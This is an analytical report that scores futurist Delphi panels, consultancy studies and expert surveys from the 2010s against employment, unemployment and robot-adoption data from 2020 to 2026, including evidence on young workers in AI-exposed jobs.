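# How well 2010s futurist panels, consultancies and expert surveys predicted AI's effects in the 2020s

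## What was forecast, by whom, and how a forecast can be scored

Between about 2010 and 2018, futurists, government agencies, consultancies, employers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) published forecasts of how automation would change work. Some estimated how many jobs machines would remove by a certain year, and others predicted the year in which AI would be able to do a particular task. Many of those years have now passed, so readers can compare the forecasts with what happened. The comparison is difficult because the forecasters used very different methods and often meant different things by a job "lost" to a machine.

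### Why forecasts multiplied after 2010

Fear of machines taking jobs is much older than AI. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* (Autor, 2015) cites the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early 19th century and the commission on automation that US President Lyndon Johnson appointed in 1964. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work".

The worry that machines would take jobs returned after the financial crisis. Autor and Dorn noted in *Robots Create Jobs* that four years after the recession officially ended, the United States still had two million fewer jobs than before it, although productivity had risen strongly. Some commentators blamed machines for the lack of jobs.

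Computers were also getting better at work that few people had thought of as routine. Economists had long expected them to take over tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and leave most other work to people. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University argued that machine learning and robotics had extended automation beyond rule-based tasks, and rated 47% of US jobs as at high risk of automation. Coelli and Borland (2019), two Australian economists, later traced most of the headlines about mass job loss to that study.

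The 18 forecasts listed in MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018) differ even for the same year. For 2020, the research firm Gartner expected automation to remove 1.8 million jobs worldwide and create 2.3 million, while the World Economic Forum expected a loss of 7.1 million and a gain of 2 million in just 15 countries. *Robots, Automation, and Employment* (Wolters, 2020) found estimates ranging from 10 million to 800 million jobs at risk worldwide over the next decade or so.

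Six kinds of forecaster account for most of this output:

- **Futurist networks** bring together people who study the future for a living. The Millennium Project, a think tank with 56 national and regional groups, asks those groups to nominate experts for its panels.
- **Government foresight agencies** ask scientists and engineers which technologies will arrive, and when. Japan has run such surveys since 1971, and NISTEP, the Japanese science policy institute behind them, drew on 2,900 experts for its picture of society around 2025.
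- **Technology experts** are internet researchers, engineers, executives and writers who answer questionnaires from bodies such as the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation.
- **Consultancies**, among them McKinsey and Forrester, build numerical models of what machines could do and how fast firms will buy them.
- **Employers** report their own hiring and staffing plans, most prominently to the World Economic Forum.
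- **AI researchers** estimate when machines will match people at given tasks. A group of them also supplied the judgements behind the Oxford study.

### How experts gave their answers

Many futurists and government agencies used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, developed in the 1950s and 1960s. It surveys experts in several rounds and lets each one see the group's anonymous answers and revise their own. Its inventors wanted the benefit of many minds without the drawbacks of a meeting. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, names three: the person who talks most sways the group, much of the talk is irrelevant to the problem, and people feel pressure to conform.

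Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, explains the procedure with an imaginary panel on when people will land on Mars. It runs as follows:

1. The organisers choose a panel, usually of 15 to 35 people, for what its members know. They search publications, ask institutions for names and ask experts to recommend other experts.
2. In the first round each expert privately gives a date.
3. In the second round the organisers show everyone the range of dates. They ask the experts with the earliest and latest dates to think again and to give reasons. One might expect a late landing because robots can do the job more cheaply.
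4. In the third round the experts see the new group answer and a summary of those reasons. They may change their dates or rebut the arguments, for instance by replying that some engineering work needs a human being on the spot.
5. In a fourth and final round they see the rebuttals and answer once more. The group's forecast is an average of these last answers, commonly the median, which is the middle answer when all are in order.

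Some Delphi surveys have fewer than four rounds; the Japanese ones have mostly had two. Answers tend to converge, and *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that most of the movement comes between the first and second rounds. This convergence doesn't show that the answers are accurate. According to NISTEP, it happens as some respondents adopt the mainstream view, which they might do whether or not that view is right. Dalkey's 1969 experiments offer some encouragement, since anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them worse. But the participants were university students answering almanac questions with known answers.

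A Real-Time Delphi is an online Delphi without rounds, in which the group's answers update continuously and experts can revise theirs at any time. An expert enters an estimate and a reason, then sees the group's current average and other people's reasons. The expert can come back later, see whether the average has moved, and change the estimate. The forecast is the group's answer when the questionnaire closes. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study*, judged an early trial to be about as informative as the slower method with rounds. One weakness is that reconsidering is optional, whereas everyone who stays to the end of an ordinary Delphi has to reconsider. An expert who answers on the first day and never returns has seen few other opinions and has revised nothing.

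In a one-round survey, experts answer once and never see the group's answers. *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (Smith, Anderson and Rainie, 2014) describes a large one that Pew and Elon University ran between November 2013 and January 2014. Pew and Elon invited more than 12,000 people: experts from their earlier studies, members of mailing lists for internet researchers, and subscribers to Pew's own list. Nearly 1,900 answered the question of whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Pew calls this kind of opt-in survey a canvassing.

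None of these methods yields a representative sample. Gordon warns that one Delphi panel's answers cannot predict another's, and Smith and colleagues say that their results describe only the people who replied. A panel of 2,000 is not necessarily a better guide to expert opinion than a panel of 30, because a larger panel does not correct for who chose to answer.

### Four claims behind one headline

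A forecast that "robots will take half of all jobs" can rest on any of four claims. From weakest to strongest, they are that AI can do a task, that firms adopt the technology, that jobs disappear as a result, and that total employment falls. Forecasters use the term technical potential for the share of work that existing or expected technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Gross displacement is the number of jobs removed, before counting any new ones. Whether total employment falls depends on the net employment effect, which is jobs created minus jobs removed.

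An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a region has 1,000 invoice clerks and new software can do 60% of their work. By the forecast date, firms that employ 300 of the clerks have bought it. Those firms cut 100 jobs and give their remaining clerks other duties. Cheaper invoicing then attracts small businesses that used to do their own paperwork, and the extra demand creates 120 jobs for clerks, so the region ends up with 1,020 clerks.

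| Claim | Measure | Result for the clerks |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | Technical potential | 60% of the work |
| Firms adopt it | Adoption | Firms with 30% of the clerks |
| Jobs disappear | Gross displacement | 100 posts, or 10% |
| Total employment falls | Net employment effect | 20 more posts, or +2% |

A forecaster who said "60%" and one who said "no job losses overall" would both have been right about the clerks.

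Real cases look much the same. Autor cites research on cash machines, whose number in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. The machines cut the number of tellers per branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. They also made branches cheaper to run, and banks, helped by deregulation, increased their number of urban branches by over 40%. From 1980 to 2010, the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to roughly 550,000. Autor adds that this is not a general rule, because a worker whose only skill has been automated will probably do badly.

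The first two claims can come true years apart. Wolters explains that McKinsey's forecasters assumed a developer must first turn a technical ability into a product, which must then become cheaper than the worker's wage. They expected the product to take another 5 to 16 years to reach half of its possible users. A forecaster can therefore be right about what the technology will do and still be wrong by a decade about its effect on jobs.

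Readers often could not tell which claim they were looking at. For Forrester's 2017 report, Nextgov's *Predictions for What Robots Will Do to the U.S. Workforce* (2017) gives 7% of US jobs in the heading and 17% in the explanation below it. The 17% is gross displacement, and the 7% is the net loss after counting new jobs. This confusion affected the Oxford study more than any other. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, quote Frey and Osborne's statement in the study: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Frey and Osborne later asked MIT Technology Review to remove their study from its table because they had given no specific job-loss figure or date. Coelli and Borland also point out that the pair were less careful elsewhere, writing that substitution in high-risk occupations was likely "relatively soon".

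### Scoring rules

Resolving a forecast means using evidence to decide whether it came true. Each forecast gets one of four verdicts: right, wrong, not resolvable or not yet due. The verdict applies to the claim the forecaster made, so evidence that AI can do a task is not enough to mark a forecast that jobs would disappear as right.

Scoring old forecasts requires a separate "not resolvable" verdict, because many are too vague to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, contrasts a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can look up, with a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, which can't be scored without deciding how accurate "reliable" is. Muehlhauser finds a similar problem in a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access", which might mean thousands of users or billions.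 Gordon, looking back at the 1964 Delphi he ran with Olaf Helmer, counts better weather forecasts and centralised data banks among its hits. Whether a vague forecast is scored as a success or a failure can depend on how generously the reader interprets it.

**Numerical forecasts** are scored by their signed error, the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. They are also compared with a no-change forecast, which assumes the quantity will stay at its latest known value. Suppose unemployment stands at 7%, a panel forecasts 10%, and the outcome is 6%. The panel's error is +4 percentage points and the no-change error is +1, so the panel did worse. Had the outcome been 9%, the errors would have been +1 and −2, and the panel would have done better. This benchmark suits quantities that go up and down, such as unemployment. It is too easy to beat for quantities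 that grow most years, such as the total number of jobs, because a forecaster can beat it just by continuing the trend.

**Probabilities** get a Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

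Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.21 when stating 70% and 0.30 when stating 100%.

A single Brier score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so scores should be averaged over many forecasts. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true exactly four times in five is doing well, but still scores 0.64 on the one that fails, and averages 0.16 across all five. The share of a panel that answers "yes" gets no Brier score because it is not a probability. If half the panel answers "yes", every member may still be completely sure of their answer.

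Forecasts for 2030 and later are marked only as on or off track, and are kept separate from those already due. A forecast is on track if the quantity would reach the forecast value in time at the pace of change seen up to late 2026. This verdict is weak because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then fast, so a forecast that looks far off in 2026 may still come true.

### What the scores cannot settle

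The forecasts that people remember are not a fair sample of those that forecasters made. Newspapers repeated the most alarming numbers, and cautious forecasts that little would change were less likely to be repeated. Muehlhauser finds the same problem in arguments about forecasting in general, where optimists list a few old predictions that look prescient and pessimists list a few that failed badly. Systematic reviewers also disagree. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post, summarises an essay by the writer Dan Luu, who examined futurists' past predictions in detail and, unlike earlier reviewers, judged their record quite bad. A count of hits and misses among famous forecasts is therefore only a rough guide to how well futurists or consultants predict in general.

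Many of the forecasts were also conditional. Daheim and Wintermann explain in *2050* that the Millennium Project's panel estimated future unemployment on the assumption that social, political and economic systems stayed the same. A conditional forecast can be scored like any other if its condition roughly held, but not if the condition plainly failed. Scenarios are harder to score because their authors may only have meant to show what could happen. Daheim and Wintermann write that they aimed less to give an exact forecast than to raise a set of open questions. A scenario should be scored only if its authors called it likely or attached a number to it, and even then it is fair to consider their purpose.

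Forecasts that agree may share a source. Coelli and Borland list studies for Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Africa, and one covering 40 developing countries, all of which reused Frey and Osborne's scores for individual occupations. Even the OECD's much lower estimates [started from Frey and Osborne's method](#), as the two note in the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*. Wolters traces these studies back to a workshop where machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Any errors in those labels carry over to every study built on them, so the studies count as one test of the method, however many countries they cover.

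## What happened to employment and AI use from 2020 to 2026

Global unemployment fell from about 6.1% in 2015 to 4.9% in 2025, apart from a spike in 2020 when the COVID-19 pandemic shut workplaces. Forecasts of mass job loss had usually implied that it would rise. Automation still spread. Factories had more than twice as many robots in 2025 as in 2018, and by the middle of the decade nearly half of US workers were using AI. Economists have found no sign so far that AI has cut total employment, but they disagree about whether it has made some jobs harder for young people to get.

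### World and OECD unemployment

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are looking for one and could start soon. The world unemployment rates below for years up to 2022 come from Macrotrends' *World Unemployment Rate 1960-2024*, which republishes ILO estimates. Those for 2023 and 2024 come from a later edition, *World Unemployment Rate (1991-2024)*. The 2025 rate is from the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*. The 2026 rate is an ILO projection that Lennon (2026) reported in January in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*.

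| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% | **6.6%** | 6.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% (projection) |

The pandemic makes 2020 a misleading year for judging forecasts. Suppose a panel in 2015 forecast world unemployment of 7% for 2020. The actual rate was 6.6%, so the panel's forecast would be 0.4 percentage points too high and would seem slightly better than a no-change forecast, which would be 0.5 points too low. Measured against the 2019 rate of 5.6%, the panel's forecast would be 1.4 points too high and the no-change forecast only 0.5 points too high. Unless the panel foresaw a pandemic, its forecast for 2020 should be checked against both years.

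Small errors in unemployment forecasts mean little because the actual rates are uncertain too. Our World in Data's *Unemployment rate* (2026) explains that the ILO uses statistical models to fill gaps where countries have not reported, and that the ILO warns of "substantial uncertainty" in its estimates from 2020 onwards. A panel that missed by 0.2 percentage points has therefore not clearly done worse than one that missed by 0.1, though an error of half a point or more is a safer basis for judging a forecast.

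The world unemployment rate is also an unreliable measure of how workers in poorer countries are faring. The ILO's definition of employment includes growing food for one's own use, so a factory worker who loses a job to a machine and goes back to the family farm may never count as unemployed. According to the UN Statistics Division, 57.9% of the world's workers were in informal jobs in 2025, without contracts, protections or a reliable income. That share has barely changed since 2015.

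The OECD's own monthly unemployment rate, which covers mostly rich countries, was 6.2% in October 2016, down 1.9 points from its peak in January 2013, according to RTTNews' *OECD Jobless Rate Falls In October*. Unemployment was therefore above 8% at the start of the year in which Frey and Osborne published their study, and a forecaster who expected only a recovery from the financial crisis would have done well.

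OECD unemployment peaked in April 2020 and was back down to 4.9% by September 2022. The OECD warned that the size of that fall should be treated with caution (Cyprus Shipping News, *OECD unemployment rate stable at 4.9% in September 2022*, 2022). Countries differ, for example, in whether they count people on temporary layoff as unemployed. The rate has hardly moved since, at 4.9% in October 2024 (OECD, 2024) and 5.0% in April 2026 (OECD, *Unemployment rates updated June 2026*, 2026). A record 670 million people were in work in May 2026, according to an OECD release in DevelopmentAid's *OECD job markets stay strong as real wages lag behind* (2026), although real wages were lower than five years earlier in about a third of member countries.

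### Employment in the United States

Many of the forecasts covered only the United States. Unemployment there was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It had been 4.9% in October 2016 (RTTNews) and 3.5% in September 2022 (Cyprus Shipping News).

The fall in unemployment over the past year is less encouraging than it looks. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. The number of people in work also fell, by about 120,000. If those million people had stayed in the labour force and been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%. Some of them will have retired and others may have given up looking, but the unemployment rate doesn't distinguish between them. Carl Weinberg,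 an economist whom Rainey quotes, was much more optimistic about the same report and thought that most people who wanted a job already had one.

The employment-population ratio, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who is looking for work. It fell from 59.6% to 59.3% over the year. But the ratio also falls as a population ages, even if every younger person who wants a job finds one.

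Over a single year, it is uncertain even whether employment rose or fell. In the Bureau's household survey, slightly fewer people were employed in November 2026 than a year earlier. Its employer survey, which counts jobs, showed an average gain of 67,000 a month over the 12 months before November, or about 800,000 in total. The two results differ by roughly half a percent of US employment, so neither survey could be used to check a forecast that AI would remove a few tenths of a percent of US jobs in a year.

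### Robots and AI at work

The number of industrial robots in use worldwide rose from 4.28 million in 2023 (International Federation of Robotics, *Record 4 Million Robots on Factory Floors Worldwide*, 2024) to about 4.66 million in 2024 (Daily Guardian, *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade*) and 5 million in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026).

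Most of the growth is in China. Its factories installed 354,000 of the roughly 600,000 new robots in 2025, or 59%, while US factories installed about 38,500, or 6%. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the worldwide boom in robots and wrong about its effect on American workers. The count covers only industrial robots, so it leaves out driverless cars and software that answers customers' questions.

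The best available measure of AI use is the share of workers who use it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 that put this share at close to 50% in the US. This measures adoption, the second of the four claims behind a job-loss headline, but only loosely, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and someone who hands over half of their work to it may both count as users.

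If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing unusually fast. So far, it isn't doing so worldwide. It grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division, which was faster than the 0.7% of 2023 but slightly below the average of 1.8% a year from 2015 to 2019. A world average could still hide rapid change in a few industries or countries.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

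The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and two other Stanford economists, first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

The economists sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI. An occupation's exposure is an estimate of how much of its work a language model could do, based on ratings by the AI model GPT-4. They compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

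Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower in 2026 than if it had kept pace with the other groups. This gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

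Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both exposed and other occupations. This kind of displacement is easy to miss because it affects applicants who are never hired, so nobody receives a redundancy notice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to usage data the company publishes. It did not fall in the same way where people mostly work on tasks with Claude, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in those occupations. The decline was also sharpest in the US states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce.

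The shortfall is nevertheless small next to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A gap of 21 jobs per 100 in those groups comes to at most 1.2% of all the jobs in the sample:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012

Even this figure holds only if AI caused the entire gap and none of the young people found other work. This is how Brynjolfsson and colleagues can report a large effect on one group while other researchers see little effect overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three 2025 studies, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, that also found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

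### Why economists disagree about the cause

Economists disagree most about what happened to young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap, and other economists have proposed several alternative explanations.

One alternative explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and discourage firms from hiring. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation "flawed" and suggested that the Stanford team test for interest rates. Young workers' employment growth differs by 17.9 percentage points between the groups least and most exposed to AI. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates only reduces the gap to 17.8 points. This is good evidence against the interest-rate explanation, but it is not decisive, because the measure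 of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and may work poorly for office jobs.

Timing is another difficulty, because Frank and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the ADP records, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came after November 2022, when relative employment was roughly back to its level of 2018 and 2019, so the end of the boom doesn't explain them.

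Education is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this, the gap shrinks from 17.9 points to 9.1. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0, which is no longer statistically significant. The pandemic may have disrupted students' education and made employers less keen on recent graduates. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll records don't show which explanation is right, so the gap is better read as a range of about 9 to 18 points.

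The studies disagree partly because they use different data. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI and falling employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to ADP's records and still found that AI exposure predicted less hiring of young people.

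The ADP sample is not nationally representative. It contains few small firms and, because it follows the same firms throughout, leaves out those that opened or closed. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the least and most exposed young workers was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ADP gap for a comparable period was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most on education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau has also changed how it weights the survey, which may account for some of the difference. The evidence that hiring of young office workers fell is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the fall across the whole economy remains uncertain.

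Youth unemployment offers only a rough check. In North America it rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 9.8% in 2025, according to ILO figures in Xinhua's *Le chômage des jeunes progresse dans le monde (OIT)* (2026). Across the G7 it fell by half a percentage point in July 2026, partly because of a decline in the United States, according to the OECD's *Unemployment rates updated September 2026* (2026). Both figures cover young people in every occupation, so neither isolates the effect of AI.

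### Which forecasts these figures can score

Unemployment can stay low even when many jobs are eliminated, as long as new jobs replace them. US payrolls shrank by only 6,000 in November 2026, but couriers and messengers lost 22,000 jobs while health care gained 17,000. These industry figures are also net, so employers must have cut at least 22,000 courier jobs and probably more. None of the series here measures how many jobs were lost to automation.

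Other causes also affect the totals. Ageing especially complicates the comparison because it affects both unemployment and robot use. When many people retire, fewer are left looking for work, and firms short of staff have more reason to buy machines. The International Federation of Robotics expects demographic change to support demand for robots. A country could therefore have many robots and low unemployment without either having caused the other.

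Forecasts of a measured quantity, such as the unemployment rate or the number of robots in use, can still be scored with confidence. If the forecaster gave only a number, the score doesn't depend on what caused the outcome, although a panel that was right about 2020 because of the pandemic deserves little credit.

Employment totals can firmly test a forecast of AI's net effect on jobs only if the predicted effect is large. If AI had removed a tenth of US jobs on balance, other causes would have had to add about 16 million jobs to offset the loss, and nothing in the record suggests that they did. A forecast of a 1% loss is much harder to judge because ordinary growth could offset it. Pew asked whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025, but didn't specify how many more. The totals are evidence against the experts who expected a large net loss, but they can't show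 whether AI's net effect was slightly positive or slightly negative.

Forecasts of gross displacement are even harder to judge precisely, and the evidence has to come from studies of particular occupations. Employment figures can't be used to test claims about technical potential.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Use in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| World unemployment | 6.1% (2015), 6.6% (2020) | 4.9% (2025) | Firm for errors of half a point or more |
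| OECD unemployment | 6.2% (October 2016) | 5.0% (April 2026) | Firm |
| US unemployment | 4.9% (October 2016) | 4.0% (November 2026) | Firm for the rate, loose for its cause |
| US employment-population ratio | 59.6% (November 2025) | 59.3% (November 2026) | Loose, because ageing lowers it |
| Growth in world output per worker | 1.8% a year (2015–2019) | 1.7% (2025) | Loose |
| Industrial robots in use | 4.28 million (2023) | 5 million (2025) | Firm |
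| US workers who use AI | n/a | Nearly 50% (2024–2025 surveys) | Loose |
| Shortfall in employment of US workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | 15% (July 2025) | 19% (June 2026) | Loose, because the cause is in dispute |

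## Delphi panels run by futurist networks

Two futurist networks forecast unemployment rates, which makes their predictions easy to score. In 2015 the Millennium Project's panel expected global unemployment to be 11% in 2020. In 2016 TechCast, a forecasting service that began at George Washington University, expected unemployment in OECD countries to reach 10% by about 2021. Both forecasts were far too high. The Millennium Project panelists who claimed the most expertise in AI and technology were less accurate than the panel as a whole.

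### The Millennium Project's unemployment question

The Millennium Project ran its survey as a Real-Time Delphi. Daheim and Wintermann report that 298 people took part and left over 1,000 comments. The project's national and regional groups chose them as leading thinkers on work and technology. Europe supplied 37% of them and North America 33%, but only about a tenth came from Asia-Pacific and Africa, where most of the world's workers live. About 24% worked at universities, 18% in business, 16% as independent consultants or authors and 15% at think tanks. Men outnumbered women four to one. Daheim and Wintermann don't say how many participants were labour economists.

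For the unemployment question, participants had to assume that "socio-political-economic systems stay the same around the world" and that "technological acceleration, integration and globalisation continue". They estimated "what percent of the world" could be unemployed, "as we understand being employed today", in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050. Their average answers were 11%, 16%, 20% and 24%, based on 279 responses, according to Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050*.

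The conditions roughly held up to 2019. Most people still lived on wages, no large country had replaced them with a basic income, and technology kept advancing. The 2020 forecast can therefore be scored like any other. World unemployment was 6.6% that year, so the panel's forecast was 4.4 percentage points too high, while a no-change forecast from 2015 was half a point too low. The pandemic made the panel's error smaller by raising unemployment. It also broke the first condition, since many governments paid the wages of workers they had sent home. Against the 2019 rate of 5.6%, the panel's forecast was 5.4 points too high and the no-change forecast half a point too high. In both comparisons, the panel's error was at least about nine times the no-change forecast's.

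The unemployment forecast also rises fastest in the early years. It climbs from about 6% in 2015 by one point a year to 2020, then by half a point a year to 2030, and more slowly after that. This is odd because many participants argued in their comments that automation would speed up, which would put the fastest rise at the end. The question gave no current figure to start from, which may explain the mismatch. A participant who believed that 9% or 10% of the world was already unemployed, perhaps by counting people who scrape by on odd jobs, could answer 11% for 2020 and mean only a small increase. If many did so, part of the error was in their estimate of unemployment at the time.

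Averages may also have exaggerated the panel's pessimism. Daheim and Wintermann note that some participants expected 50% unemployment by 2050, or even "nearly total unemployment". The median would have been a safer summary, because a few such answers can raise an average a lot. If nine people on a panel of ten said 7% and one said 47%, the average would be 11% but the median would be 7%.

Some participants' comments differed from the panel's averages. One expected unemployment to rise by 2020 but an economic upswing to offset the rise, which was much nearer the truth than 11%. Others thought that people had exaggerated the pace of change. Participants also rated what would drive unemployment on a scale from 0 to 10, putting robotics first at 7.5, ahead of the merging of different technologies at 6.9 and AI at 6.8. Nobody has measured the separate effect of each, so the ranking can't be scored.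 But it doesn't fit well with the evidence from the United States, where the clearest signs of trouble are in office jobs exposed to language models. The panel did expect automation to reach white-collar work, and cited journalism as an early case.

The forecast of 16% world unemployment in 2030 is not yet due, but it is far off track. Unemployment would have to rise by about 11 percentage points in four years, which is 11 times as much as it rose in the first year of the pandemic. The forecasts for 2040 and 2050 are also off track, but they are still 14 and 24 years away, so it is too early to judge them.

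### Why the self-described experts did worse

Participants rated their own expertise in each subject. Those with more expertise in AI and technology expected 14% unemployment in 2020, compared with 11% for the whole panel. Those with more forecasting experience expected 27% in 2050, compared with 21% for the less experienced. Daheim and Wintermann concluded that people who knew more about technology and forecasting expected higher unemployment.

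For 2020, it was a reason to distrust them:

| Forecast for 2020 | Rate | Error against 2020 (6.6%) | Error against 2019 (5.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 2015 | 6.1% | −0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Whole panel | 11% | +4.4 points | +5.4 points |
| More AI and technology expertise | 14% | +7.4 points | +8.4 points |

The gap between experts and non-experts was wider than the gap between these numbers, because the whole panel includes the experts. If a share *s* of the panel claimed this expertise, the others averaged (11 − 14*s*) / (1 − *s*) percent. If a quarter of the panel did, the others averaged 10%. If half did, the others averaged 8% and missed the 2020 rate by only 1.4 points.

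This result comes from one question on one panel, and Daheim and Wintermann give neither the size of the groups nor the spread of answers within them. A few extreme answers in a small expert group could produce a three-point gap. Self-described experts may also differ from people whom others would call experts. The result is a reason to be wary of weighting a panel by self-rated expertise, but it is too little evidence to show that knowledge of AI makes forecasts worse in general.

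This may have happened here because people who work on AI know a lot about technical potential, but the question was about unemployment. Predicting unemployment from technical potential requires knowing how fast firms buy new machines, what they do with the staff they no longer need and where new demand comes from. One participant wrote that "everything that can be automated will be automated", which leaves out all three factors.

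Forecasting experience is not the same as a record of accuracy. Forecasts for 2050 won't come due for decades, and the futurists who made them may never find out whether they were right, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day. In *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), Hines, a futurist who co-founded the profession's association, admitted that futurists often have no credible answer when people ask about their accuracy.

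### TechCast's picture of work in 2030

William Halal of George Washington University launched TechCast in 1998. *Forecasting the Technology Revolution* (Halal, 2013) describes it as an online Delphi system. Its staff summarize the trends for and against a development. Experts then read the summary and enter their estimates, and the site averages the estimates.

*Forecasts of AI and Future Jobs in 2030* (Halal, Kolber and Davies, 2016) used this system to ask how AI would change work in OECD countries. Of TechCast's roughly 150 experts, 53 completed the survey. They read two opposing essays and background data on each type of job. Halal argued in the optimistic essay that automation lowers costs and frees people for work that machines can't do, such as leading, inventing and starting businesses. Kolber and Davies argued in the pessimistic one that AI would master most new occupations before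 people had time to retrain, and that employment would fall by at least 20%.

Both essays expected unemployment to rise. Even Halal, the optimist, expected it to exceed 10% globally, "possibly for years". Neither essay argued that unemployment would hold steady or fall, as it did over the next decade. The experts also saw background data that included TechCast's own earlier forecast of 10% unemployment in OECD countries. Their average forecast was 11%, and they may partly have been repeating what they had just read.

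| Share of the OECD labour force | 2012 (TechCast's estimate) | 2030 (average forecast) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex manual work | 19% | 18% | 5 points |
| Routine work | 35% | 17% | 8 points |
| Service and knowledge work | 34% | 31% | 9 points |
| Creative work | 4% | 15% | 12 points |
| On a guaranteed minimum income | 0% | 8% | 11 points |
| Unemployed | 8% | 11% | 6 points |

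Halal and colleagues called this outcome "Muddling Through" and described it as a period of turmoil with relatively few net job losses, but their figures show larger losses than that description suggests. The four types of work add up to 92% of the labour force in 2012 and 81% in 2030, so employment falls by 11 points, or about 12%. The forecast seems mild because 8 of those 11 points are people living on a guaranteed income, whom the table lists separately from the unemployed. By this measure, the average expert's forecast was roughly midway between no job losses and the 20% in the pessimistic essay.

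The experts disagreed most about the new categories. Their forecasts for the guaranteed income averaged 8%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 11 points. Since a share can't be below zero, many experts must have answered close to zero while a few gave very large numbers. Few of them may have expected a share near 8%.

Some of the table will be impossible to score even in 2030. Halal and colleagues counted management and the arts as service and knowledge work in the background data, but gave managers and artists as examples of creative work in the results. A researcher could move creative work well above or below 15% by deciding where managers belong. The guaranteed income has a similar problem because it could be means-tested. France had paid a means-tested minimum income since the 1980s, so the starting figure of 0% was already doubtful.

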